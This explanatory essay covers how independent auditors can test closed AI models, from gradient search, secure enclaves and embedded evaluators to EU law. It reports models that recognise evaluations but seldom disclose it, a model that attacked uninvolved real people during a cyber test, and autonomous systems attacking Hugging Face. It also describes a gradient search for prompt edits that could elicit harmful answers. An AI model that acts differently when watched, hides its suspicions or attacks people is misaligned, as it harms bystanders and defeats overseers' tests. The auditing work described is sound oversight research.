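There is some evidence that a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses Anthropic's own audits of Mythos 5.2. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internals reviewed each transcript, and a judge then scored it. The judge connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema complains that Anthropic gives little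 or no estimate of whether awareness made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

An auditor who sees only a model's replies may miss its suspicion that it is being tested. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites tests by the AI Security Institute in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions.

If a scenario involves an obviously invented company, the auditor can make a counterfactual edit, replacing the name with a realistic one and changing nothing else, and then resample. If the rate of bad behaviour rises from 2% to 20%, the name mattered, and the original test probably understated the risk. However, the realistic name may also have changed the apparent stakes, so the auditor should try several names, some realistic and some not.

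If the rate stays the same, the result is harder to interpret. The model may behave the same way whether or not it suspects a test, or it may have recognised the test from another clue, such as an overly tidy scenario. Removing one clue at a time can miss this, just as deleting one blood result at a time could miss the effect of all three. The auditor could rewrite the whole scenario to be more realistic, but that would change many things at once. Models also seldom mention their suspicions, so the auditor can't confirm from the replies that an edit removed them.

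In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation. During a cyber evaluation by the AI Security Institute in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi and colleagues recreated the evaluation in simulations, where the model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results for other companies' models.

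## Letting auditors compute gradients without handing over the weights

A gradient search has to run on a computer that holds the weights, but a company could run it on its own machines and send the auditor only the results. Whether that is safe depends on what the company is trying to protect.

### What companies have to lose

A company that loses a copy of its weights cannot recall it. Whoever has the copy can run the model without the company's filters and fine-tune it to stop refusing requests.

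Outsiders can also work out weights from other numbers. Suppose a layer multiplies an activation of 2 by a weight of 3 and passes on 6. Anyone who sees the 2 and the 6 can divide to recover the weight. Casper and colleagues give products like this as an example of information that could let auditors reconstruct a model, whereas sharing a small subset of the weights would probably be harmless. Gradients can reveal just as much. If a model's score is 3a − 2b, its gradient is (3, −2), which is the list of weights. Language models are not linear, but a layer of one was once recovered even from ordinary token probabilities.

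Companies also want to hide how they built a model. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, note that even the size of the weights can be highly sensitive. Their company, Tinfoil, sells secure computing services. Charnock and colleagues add that evaluators who work with several developers could accidentally carry know-how from one to another.

The last concern is misuse. Someone who can search for the edit that makes a chatbot recommend emergency care could also search for one that makes it explain how to produce a poison. Keeping the weights secret does not prevent this, because the search returns a working attack. The company has to limit who can search and what they can search for.

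These concerns are serious, but they apply to employees too. Casper and colleagues think employees may be more likely than auditors to pass know-how to competitors, because AI companies regularly recruit from one another. They are less sure that a company without outside legal backing could enforce its rules on auditors as firmly as on its staff.

Researchers have proposed four main arrangements, which can be combined.

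| Arrangement | What the auditor submits | Where it runs | What comes back | What could leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research API | Code that uses activations or gradients | The company's servers | The values that the approved code returns | Weights or design details, if the outputs are too rich |
| Mock model | Code written and tested on a fake version | The company's servers | The answer to an approved question | The same, plus any design details the mock copies |
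| Secure room | Nothing, because the auditor works on site | The company's computers | Findings the company has cleared | Whatever the auditor sees and remembers |
| Secure hardware | Encrypted tests, and code that both sides have approved | A sealed part of a processor | Results, for whoever the two sides have agreed | Anything that gets past flaws in the hardware or code |

### A research API

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a service supported by the US National Science Foundation, already offers remote white-box access to open models. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works. A researcher writes ordinary Python code that specifies which of the model's internal values to read, change or differentiate. The NNsight library turns this code into a graph of operations and sends it to NDIF. The servers insert those operations into the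 model's calculation and return only the values the researcher marked for saving.

NDIF ran a pilot with Llama 3.1 405B, which is too large for one GPU. It splits such a model into shards, sends the whole graph to each shard and gathers the results at the first.

Anthropic had earlier built a similar internal tool, Garçon, which runs whatever code its researchers write. This makes it unsafe for users to share a copy of the model, so each needs a separate one. NDIF's graphs let many users share one copy, and a company could also inspect each graph before running it.

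NDIF does not provide access to closed models. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues say that companies could adopt the same design while keeping their weights secret. Anyone can download the weights of an open model, so NDIF mainly has to stop users from interfering with each other. But a company would also have to reject requests that return its weights, or numbers from which someone could calculate them.

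### One search, run remotely

Suppose a health chatbot reads a patient's 200-token message and recommends a routine appointment. An auditor wants to know which small edit would have led it to recommend emergency care. With a research API, the search could go as follows:

1. The auditor writes a loss that is low when the model is likely to begin its reply with "Go to the emergency department now".
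2. The auditor tests the search code on an open model, then sends the code and the patient's message to the company.
3. The company checks the code and runs it. One forward and one backward pass give a predicted effect for each of about 20 million swaps.
4. The code discards unnatural replacements, runs the 500 most promising swaps through the model and ranks them by the loss it measures.
5. The company returns the best 50 swaps, in order.
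6. The auditor tries them on the public chatbot, with 30 replies each. At the earlier estimate of 1.7 cents per call, this costs about $26.

A model that reasons before it replies complicates steps 3 and 4. The gradient is computed with one sample of reasoning held fixed, so it misses any effect an edit has by changing the reasoning. The code should therefore generate new reasoning for each swap it tests. The company can do this on its servers without showing the reasoning to the auditor.

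The ranked list reveals far less than the gradient would. For a model with a hidden size of 4,096, the gradient for this message contains about 820,000 numbers, or 1.6 megabytes at 16 bits each. Identifying one swap out of 20 million takes about 24 bits, so a list of 50 takes about 150 bytes, roughly 10,000 times less than the gradient. A million such lists would total 150 megabytes. A model with 400 billion weights, stored at 8 bits each, takes up 400 gigabytes, so the lists could hold at most 0.04% of the model.

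However, 150 bytes is enough to reveal a small secret such as the hidden size. A dishonest auditor could write code that picks swaps to encode such a secret, or a few chosen weights, so the company has to read the code as well as limit the output. It should also avoid returning the predicted effects of all 20 million swaps. With enough of them, the auditor could work out the hidden size and much of the embedding table, in the same way that logits revealed the last layer.

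The auditor has to trust that the company searched the right model, with the system prompt its customers get, and that the list is complete. If changing "Black" to "white" were the most effective edit, the company could delete it before sending the list. Even if the auditor thought to test that swap and caught the omission, the company could plausibly blame the first-order estimate, which often misses good swaps.

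### Writing the test on a mock model

An API with fixed functions lets auditors run only the tests its designers expected. *How to audit an AI model owned by someone else (part 1)*, from the privacy software non-profit OpenMined, proposes a more flexible version. The company gives the auditor a fake model and fake data that behave like the real ones from a programmer's point of view. The auditor can write any test that runs on the fakes and submit the code. If the company approves, it runs the code on the real model and the auditor downloads the result.

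A mock with random weights would be enough to test whether a gradient search runs without crashing. To find out whether the search produces sensible edits, or whether testing 500 swaps is better than testing 50, the auditor needs a working model, such as an open one behind the same interface. The mock can also reveal confidential details about the real model. If their embedding tables are the same size, the auditor learns the real model's hidden size before submitting anything.

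The company still sees the auditor's code and, without other protections, the prompts. OpenMined's proposal also lets the company decide whether to release the result, so it could refuse after seeing an embarrassing list of swaps. A fairer rule would require the company to approve the code and the size of the output beforehand, and then release whatever the code returns.

### Working in a secure room

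An auditor at the company's offices could compute gradients directly and change the search as soon as they saw the results. OpenMined describes a stricter precedent, the US government's Federal Statistical Research Data Centers. Researchers leave their electronics outside, write their analysis on a secure computer and go home without the results. Staff then review the code, run it and send out the results. An auditor working this way would lose much of the advantage of being on site.

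*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) argues for on-site work because physical controls can protect sensitive systems better than remote ones. But visitors are more likely to come across secrets unrelated to the audit. The paper suggests supervising them, keeping them away from unrelated work, limiting what they take off site and imposing cooling-off periods by contract.

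Outside evaluators carried out on-site assessments at Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026, but neither assessment tested gradient access. An evaluator from the non-profit METR spent three weeks at Anthropic probing the systems that monitor its AI agents. METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating a security incident and could not even query the model involved.

### Sealing both sides' secrets in hardware

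In the first three arrangements, the company can see the auditor's tests and could train on them, even by accident. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that existing methods neglect this problem.

A secure enclave protects both sides. It is a sealed part of a processor that encrypts everything it holds in memory, so even the computer's owner cannot read it. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip. The chip uses this key to sign a fingerprint of the software it is running, and anyone can check the signature. The company and the auditor first agree on the software and check the fingerprint. The company then sends its weights and the auditor sends the tests, both encrypted. The enclave runs the agreed code, releases the results and shuts down.

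If the enclave sent the list straight to the auditor, the company could not edit it, which would solve the problem of the deleted swap. But the company also could not inspect the list for leaked weights, so it would depend even more on its review of the code.

In 2024, OpenMined tried this with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that the trial ran on an NVIDIA H100 GPU and used GPT-2 in place of Anthropic's model and five rows of public data in place of the institute's tests. Agreeing on the computation and running it took 28 minutes, even with everyone on the same call. The transfer and computation took only 71 seconds of that.

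The first trial with a real closed model came in 2026. Google announced it on 27 August in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026). The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on unpublished prompts from MLCommons, an industry group that develops benchmarks. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran its own prompts. The evaluators could not see the weights, and Google could not see the prompts or replies.

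These protections had gaps, which Google and its partners acknowledge in their technical report, *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026). They had planned to let each side hide only code that used operations known not to send data out. But rewriting Gemini's software to meet that rule was too much work, so Google ran some code that no outsider could inspect. AVERI knew this and accepted it. Google's services also signed and verified the fingerprint. An enclave is supposed to be secure unless the cloud provider and chip manufacturer collude, but here the cloud provider also owned the model and vouched for the software.

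The pilot also involved only prompts and replies. A design from the Brussels think tank Pour Demain would let auditors compute input gradients inside an enclave, with controls on what leaves it. According to McCann-Sayles and Verma, Pour Demain has tested part of the idea on GLM-5.1, an open model with about 744 billion weights, using eight H200 GPUs. That test used a tool for reading activations, and the published timings do not cover gradients. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes a similar system, but according to the paper, the part that would give auditors internal signals still has to be built and tested.

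Cryptographic proofs could replace some of the trust in hardware. FlashProve can prove which weights produced a reply, but a gradient search would also need a proof of the backward pass.

None of these trials gave an outsider gradients on a closed frontier model. *Double Blind Evals* says that many evaluators get direct access to weights for certain high-stakes tests, such as probing activations, but that these evaluators tend to have close ties to the developer, and some are its own employees. In May 2026, Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates models for AI companies, was still calling for outside evaluators to get white-box access. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a gap between the secure auditing systems that are possible and those in use.

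### Who approves a request

In most of these arrangements, the company decides which code to run. *Privacy-preserving third-party audits on Unreleased Digital Assets with PySyft*, a case study on the UK government's website, warns that a company could build an API for only the audits it likes and reject others as too expensive. Casper and colleagues suggest that companies should be able to object to particular requests and have someone adjudicate, but they do not say who. An adjudicator would need enough technical knowledge to judge whether a list of 50 swaps could leak a model.

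Approval could also slow down the search. A gradient search recomputes the gradient after every swap, so an edit of five swaps could need five requests. At 28 minutes each, the requests would take more than two hours, nearly all of it spent on approvals. The company could instead approve the whole search at once, but then the auditor could not reject a nonsensical swap before the search built on it.

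### Computing costs and large models

Running 500 edited versions of a 200-token message takes 100,000 input tokens, which would cost $1 at GPT-6 Astra's list price. One backward pass to the inputs takes about as much arithmetic as one more forward pass. A long system prompt or fresh reasoning for every swap would raise the cost, but it would still be a tiny fraction of the $10 million estimated earlier for trying every swap through the API.

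The engineering is harder because companies serve models with software optimised for forward passes, and reading a model's internals can mean turning some of those optimisations off. In one set of timings that McCann-Sayles and Verma report, a task took 0.45 seconds with normal software and 1.57 seconds with the tool that reads activations. Moving it into a secure enclave raised the time to 2.17 seconds. The enclave therefore added less time than the tool did, and McCann-Sayles and Verma think better software could reduce the slowdown.

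The largest models run on several machines at once. *vLLM-Lens*, a tool for reading the activations of open models, has worked on the trillion-parameter Kimi-K2.5 across four machines, but without secure hardware. The Gemini pilot used a single GPU, and its organisers describe enclaves that span many machines as the next milestone. Splitting a model also creates new ways to leak information. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues warn that the timing of messages between GPUs could reveal details of the model's design.

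### Repeating the audit later

An auditor with remote access can rerun a search only while the company keeps the model available, whereas an auditor with a copy of an open model can rerun it years later. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) notes that companies often replace old versions without notice. If a company withdraws a model and then disputes a finding, the auditor may have only a list of swaps that nobody outside the company can check.

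The request is easy to save because an NNsight graph is a small text file that can be run again. The company would also have to archive the weights, the system prompt and the software, and agree to rerun old requests for a fixed period. The auditor would also need a fingerprint of the weights. In the enclave trials, the signed fingerprint covered the software, and the company supplied the weights separately. Unless the auditor has a fingerprint of the weights that matches the model customers used, the company could rerun the search on different weights and report that the problem had never existed.

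## What access independent auditors have in practice

In late 2026, an outsider's access to a closed model depended mainly on their relationship with its owner. Most academics and members of the public had ordinary customer accounts. A few evaluation organisations had contracts that let them see more. Government bodies tested some models under voluntary agreements, and EU law gave the European Commission power to demand access.

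### Testing as an ordinary customer

A customer account is enough for the kind of test that Ramaswamy and colleagues ran on ChatGPT Health, but some common auditing techniques may break the terms that customers have to accept. OpenAI's terms of use have for years prohibited collecting output automatically, bypassing rate limits or safety measures, trying to discover how the models work internally, and using output to develop competing models. A script that sends ChatGPT the same message 30 times probably counts as automatic collection, and a surrogate trained on a closed model's replies might count as a competing model. An auditor who wants to know which prompts produce dangerous advice has to try to get past the safety measures.

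OpenAI's API is meant for programs, so automation is allowed there. But the API gives access to models, not to a finished consumer product such as ChatGPT Health.

A company can enforce its terms by closing accounts. In September 2024, some users asked OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, about its hidden reasoning, as an auditor might reasonably do. OpenAI then warned them that they could lose access.

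Rate limits are mostly an inconvenience. The shortlist search described earlier takes 20 minutes at the rate OpenAI allows its largest customers, and would take ten hours at 500 requests a minute.

Withdrawing a model causes more lasting damage, because nobody can rerun experiments on it. In March 2023, OpenAI gave users a few days' notice that it would withdraw Codex, a code-writing model that about 100 academic papers had used. After complaints, it agreed to keep Codex available to researchers who applied for access.

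In March 2024, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed protections for good-faith testing in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. Companies would promise not to sue researchers or close their accounts if the researchers followed rules on disclosing what they found. An independent party would decide who qualified or hear appeals. More than 350 people signed an open letter in support.

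Researchers also sought an exemption from the part of US copyright law that bans breaking the digital locks on copyrighted works. It would have covered people who test AI systems for bias and other harmful output. The Librarian of Congress refused in October 2024 on the advice of the US Copyright Office, which thought the researchers' difficulties came mostly from the companies' terms and account bans, which an exemption would not affect. The refusal therefore left it largely to the companies to decide whether to allow such testing, as the safe harbour proposal had assumed.

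### What contracted evaluators usually get

Companies have given selected organisations early access to models for several years. Before releasing Claude Mythos 5.1, for example, Anthropic gave METR (2026) ten business days of API access with the model's reasoning visible. METR ran a few tests of its own but relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, questionnaire answers and an interview with one employee. METR drafted a summary of its findings, Anthropic had the chance to edit it, and METR approved the final text.

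Auditors who can see a model's reasoning have an advantage over those with only a customer account. When they delete a sentence from a prompt, they can see whether the reasoning changed as well as the answer, and whether the reasoning mentions a possible test. But they still have to choose their edits by trial and error.

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes the company's terms for external testers. OpenAI had let some testers read models' raw reasoning and given others versions with fewer safeguards. Its contracts required testers to get written approval before publishing and made the output of unreleased models confidential. A tester who found a worrying counterfactual in an unreleased model would therefore have needed OpenAI's permission to disclose it.

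The same document describes how OpenAI kept the deepest form of testing for itself. Before releasing the weights of gpt-oss, OpenAI fine-tuned the model to find out how dangerous somebody could make it. It asked outsiders to review the method and results but not to repeat the work, saying that few organisations outside the major AI companies had the infrastructure. OpenAI changed the procedure in response to the reviewers' comments.

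Access grew in 2026. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR use their most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning. Then OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a finished model could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. More broadly, it argues that a model can do harm inside a company long before release, and that the risk depends as much on the company's monitoring and procedures as on the model.

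In September, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to give outside evaluators access like that of employees.

### Anthropic's agreement with METR

Anthropic was the first developer to give outside auditors employee-like access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, it said it had begun to give a METR team this access. The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that six METR employees received company computers, desks and access to internal tools roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment team. According to the same article, Anthropic encouraged its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues working on the same risks.

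METR can publish its analysis of Anthropic's risks, incidents and safeguards without the company's approval. Anthropic can still require METR to remove information in certain predefined categories, and it has the final say on what falls within them. METR can also say publicly what access it received.

Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged material and information about its models' architecture from evaluators. It says it withholds the architecture because evaluators also work with other companies and could leak details by accident, and because those details seldom matter for assessing risk. It will share them when they do matter, if someone inside the company explicitly approves.

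This exception could restrict gradient search, because an ordinary search would reveal the model's hidden size, which is part of its architecture. A tool that returned only a ranked list of edits would not reveal it, so the exception does not rule out gradient search altogether. Whether METR's team can use gradients in practice depends on what the internal tools allow and how strictly Anthropic applies the exception.

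Anthropic's agreement with METR is the highest of three tiers. In the lowest, Anthropic decides what to share for a narrow investigation and must approve publication. In the middle tier, evaluators see less than METR does but have similar rights to publish. In October, all of Anthropic's other evaluators were still at an early stage with narrower rights. One of them, the biosecurity group SecureBio, had earlier reviewed part of a risk report without being based at the company. It received the unedited report and 110 pages of extra material, and Anthropic answered more than 70 follow-up questions over two months.

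### OpenAI's first four assessors

In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The details of these agreements vary widely. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes much of what OpenAI and the assessors published in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The table below compares the four agreements with the one between METR and Anthropic. A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved partway through training.

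| Evaluator | Access described | Questions | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal tools and systems, except customer data, privileged material and architecture | Risk levels, incidents and safeguards, analysed by METR | No approval needed, but Anthropic can redact predefined categories |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, monitoring records, and tools and compute for its own tests | Four agreed claims about whether models work against human control | Two reports, with redactions of confidential information |
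| Goodfire at OpenAI | Model internals, analysed on Goodfire's platform | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Some findings, though OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |
| METR at OpenAI | Samples from checkpoints of one large training run, transcripts and monitoring records | METR sets the priorities within that run | Subject to OpenAI's rules on publication and disclosure periods |
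| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models with raw reasoning, transcripts, and selected internal tests | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests work | Transluce controls the text, but OpenAI can redact it and bar results on internal-only models |

Goodfire's project is the only one of the four with OpenAI that is described as an analysis of model internals, which would normally include activations. OpenAI's descriptions of the work with Apollo, Goodfire and METR's alignment team, as Mowshowitz quotes them, don't mention token probabilities, gradients or fine-tuning, and neither do the terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. But none of these sources rules them out. METR may carry out "elicitation experiments", a term that sometimes covers fine-tuning, and an assessor who could run any code on a checkpoint could compute gradients on it.

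Even without gradients, an evaluator with access to training checkpoints can run a counterfactual test that no customer can. Suppose a model cheats on programming tasks when the prompt says that a program will grade the result, and stops cheating when that sentence is deleted. The evaluator could repeat the test on ten checkpoints to find when in training the sentence began to matter, and then look at what the model was learning at the time.

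Goodfire's researchers have the deepest access to the models' internals, but the public may learn the least from it. They mainly help OpenAI monitor and improve its training, and they report chiefly to OpenAI's researchers. This looks much like contract work to Mowshowitz. It may well make the models safer, but it is closer to engineering support than to an independent audit.

Transluce's staff can test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but their terms also bar them from publishing the results. The unredacted report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If the staff found an edit that made an internal model deceptive, they would report it to the committee but could not make it public. Transluce can also ask for more access during the six weeks, and has promised to report which requests OpenAI refuses.

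Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. The team can't publish anything based on a conversation with an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or the team can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but it can't ask for redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable.

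Several researchers think OpenAI has fallen short of its September promise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who says that the assessors can't read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four groups seem to be allowed to talk to employees. Von Arx argues that these conversations matter because employees "help you find your blind spots". OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list. Transluce itself writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

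The critics are right on this point, but some audit questions don't need employee-like access. To test whether an edit changes a model's answer, an assessor needs the model, a budget for samples and permission to publish, and the company's Slack would add little. Slack and conversations with staff matter much more for finding out what the company knows about its models and has not disclosed.

### What METR saw and what it could publish

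An auditor with generous access may still be unable to show anyone else the evidence. On 5 November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR reports that it could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

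METR was allowed to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from this report, whereas the terms it had announced three weeks earlier limited redactions to predefined categories. The report is therefore not a fair test of the new terms. It does show how much a reader may have to rely on the evaluator's judgement, particularly because METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

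One disclosed difference between the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report concerns the speed-up from AI. The public version described it as significant but less than twofold. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher, though Anthropic thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement was not false, but readers could easily have taken it to mean a figure well below two.

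METR also reviewed Anthropic's broader argument about these risks in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thinks those models may already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

An October review of a different section had a similar pattern, according to 春夏冬. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities rather than the safeguards. The private version of Anthropic's report included examples of past worrying behaviour and of how the monitoring had responded. After reading them, METR judged some risks higher, and the monitoring weaker, than the public version suggested, and recommended that Anthropic publish four of the withheld items.

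Any customer can check an auditor's counterfactual on a public product until the product changes, for example by deleting the blood results from a message to see whether the crisis banner appears. A finding about an internal model may be more important, but outsiders have to trust the people who reported it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, said at a conference that reproducing a test can require the model's weights and that inconsistent methods make results hard to compare.

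### Whether the evaluators are independent

On 18 September, before either company had announced its terms, more than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations signed an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They called on all frontier AI companies to:

- use evaluators that the companies do not own or govern, that have no other significant business with them, and whose payment does not depend on the findings;
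- bring in several organisations with different expertise, and let them report disagreements;
- allow evaluators to publish their methods, findings and terms, subject only to a time-limited redaction process for a few specified interests;
- protect evaluators from lawsuits and loss of funding if the findings are unflattering;
- give evaluators the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments.

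The last condition would probably settle whether evaluators can use gradients, since they could use whatever tools a company's own senior risk assessors use. The signatories include Stephen Casper, lead author of the 2024 case for white-box audits, and several people employed by evaluation organisations, who would gain from more evaluation work but would also have to work under the conditions.

Both companies fall short of these standards in places. The ban on Transluce publishing results about internal models is hard to reconcile with the third condition. The redactions in METR's November report are harder to judge, because the letter allows companies to protect critical intellectual property, and only someone who has read the redacted passages can tell whether they contain any.

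Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR's oversight of Anthropic is unsound. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would normally have to step aside. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff to supervise a company of Anthropic's size and no authority that Anthropic can't take away.

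METR's record partly answers the first objection, because METR has criticised Anthropic in public. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report and wrote that its evidence did not adequately support its conclusion. METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey response as a negative one, and it accepted the conclusion only because of other evidence that had appeared since. But METR has mostly agreed with the company on the overall level of risk, and nobody knows what would happen if it announced that a profitable model was too dangerous to use.

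METR works inside Anthropic at the company's invitation, so it lacks the authority of the bank examiners to whom Anthropic compares its evaluators. Regulators place those examiners inside large banks. The examiners work for a government agency, and a bank can't remove them. Apollo Research concedes in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that such evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies ignore the findings.

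Funding is a further difficulty. Transluce accepts computing and workspace from OpenAI but no other payment, and METR has discussed using its own funds for part of its work at Anthropic. Anthropic pays the consultancy Accenture directly for a similar role. Anthropic says it would prefer a pooled or government fund, but that neither exists. It has set a target date of 15 December 2026 for a proposal on how governments could support evaluators inside companies.

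The companies argue that they should keep control because some safety information would help attackers or competitors. That risk is a good reason to limit what evaluators publish and, in a few cases, what they see. But a court, a regulator or an agreed arbitrator could decide which passages to restrict, so the risk does not justify leaving that decision to the company.

### Access that the law provides

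Government testers can get access that most outsiders can't, but they have often depended on the companies' consent. The US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 to test major models before and after release. The UK set up its AI Security Institute without legal power to demand access to a model. The institute tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with Anthropic's cooperation.

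Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose AI model to investigate risks that could affect the EU as a whole, or to check that a company complies with the law when its documents are not enough to judge this. The Commission can request access through an API or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", and can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. A company that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These enforcement powers apply from 2 August 2026.

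Article 92 of the Act does not mention gradients, but its wording seems broad enough to cover them. If API access were not enough to answer the Commission's question, the Commission could argue that a gradient search was an appropriate technical means. Independent auditors have no such right of their own and can get access to a model under Article 92 only if the Commission appoints them.

A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how companies can meet the Act's duties for the most capable models. Signatories must use independent outside evaluators before release, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has searched and found no qualified evaluator. After release, they must give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the most capable version, the version with the fewest safeguards, and the models' reasoning where it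 exists. This would give evaluators more access than an ordinary API does, but still far short of access to gradients.

The code also contains something close to the safe harbour that researchers proposed in 2024. Companies promise not to retaliate against these evaluators, legally or technically, for testing a model or publishing what they find. In exchange, the evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse personal data, endanger the public or use findings as a threat, and they must follow the company's disclosure procedure. But each company sets its own criteria for choosing evaluators, so a researcher with an ordinary account may not be covered. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and Meta refused.

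US law relies more on disclosure. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to say to what extent they have used outside evaluators. A developer that used none could comply by saying so. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required annual independent audits, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, also relies mainly on what developers publish and report about themselves.

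Companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in 2026. Anthropic describes it as a pledge to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators, which a company can do without granting any particular level of access. OpenAI presents its November programme as a way of keeping that pledge. Mowshowitz finds this plausible but insists that the programme does not keep the stronger promise of employee-like access.

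### A right to an explanation

European law also gives some rights to the person affected by a decision. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided in February 2025, a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check found that she could not afford it. She asked the credit agency to explain. The EU Court of Justice ruled that data protection law entitled her to an intelligible account of how the agency had used her personal data to reach the result. Neither a complicated formula nor a description of every step in the calculation would be enough.

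The court accepted counterfactual explanations, saying that a company could sufficiently explain a decision by telling the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. This is very close to what Wachter and colleagues had proposed eight years earlier. However, the court offered this as only one acceptable form of explanation, and it did not require companies to give the smallest change that would have altered the result. An agency might truthfully tell the customer that she would have passed with ten times her income, though she could object that this did not help her understand or contest the decision.

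The duty falls on whoever makes the automated decision, which in this case was the credit agency. It covers only decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, so it excludes most chatbot replies.

The customer may have no way to check the company's explanation, because they cannot apply again with a slightly different income or credit history, whereas an auditor with an API can send an edited prompt 30 times. If the company claims that a full explanation would reveal trade secrets, it has to show the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the customer may see. Those bodies could check a counterfactual against the real system if they had the expertise and the company had kept the version that made the decision.

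A decision-maker may not have access to the model's internals either. A lender that used GPT-6 Astra through OpenAI's API to assess applicants would owe them an explanation but could not use gradients to search for one. Like any other API customer, it would have to edit the applications and sample new outputs.
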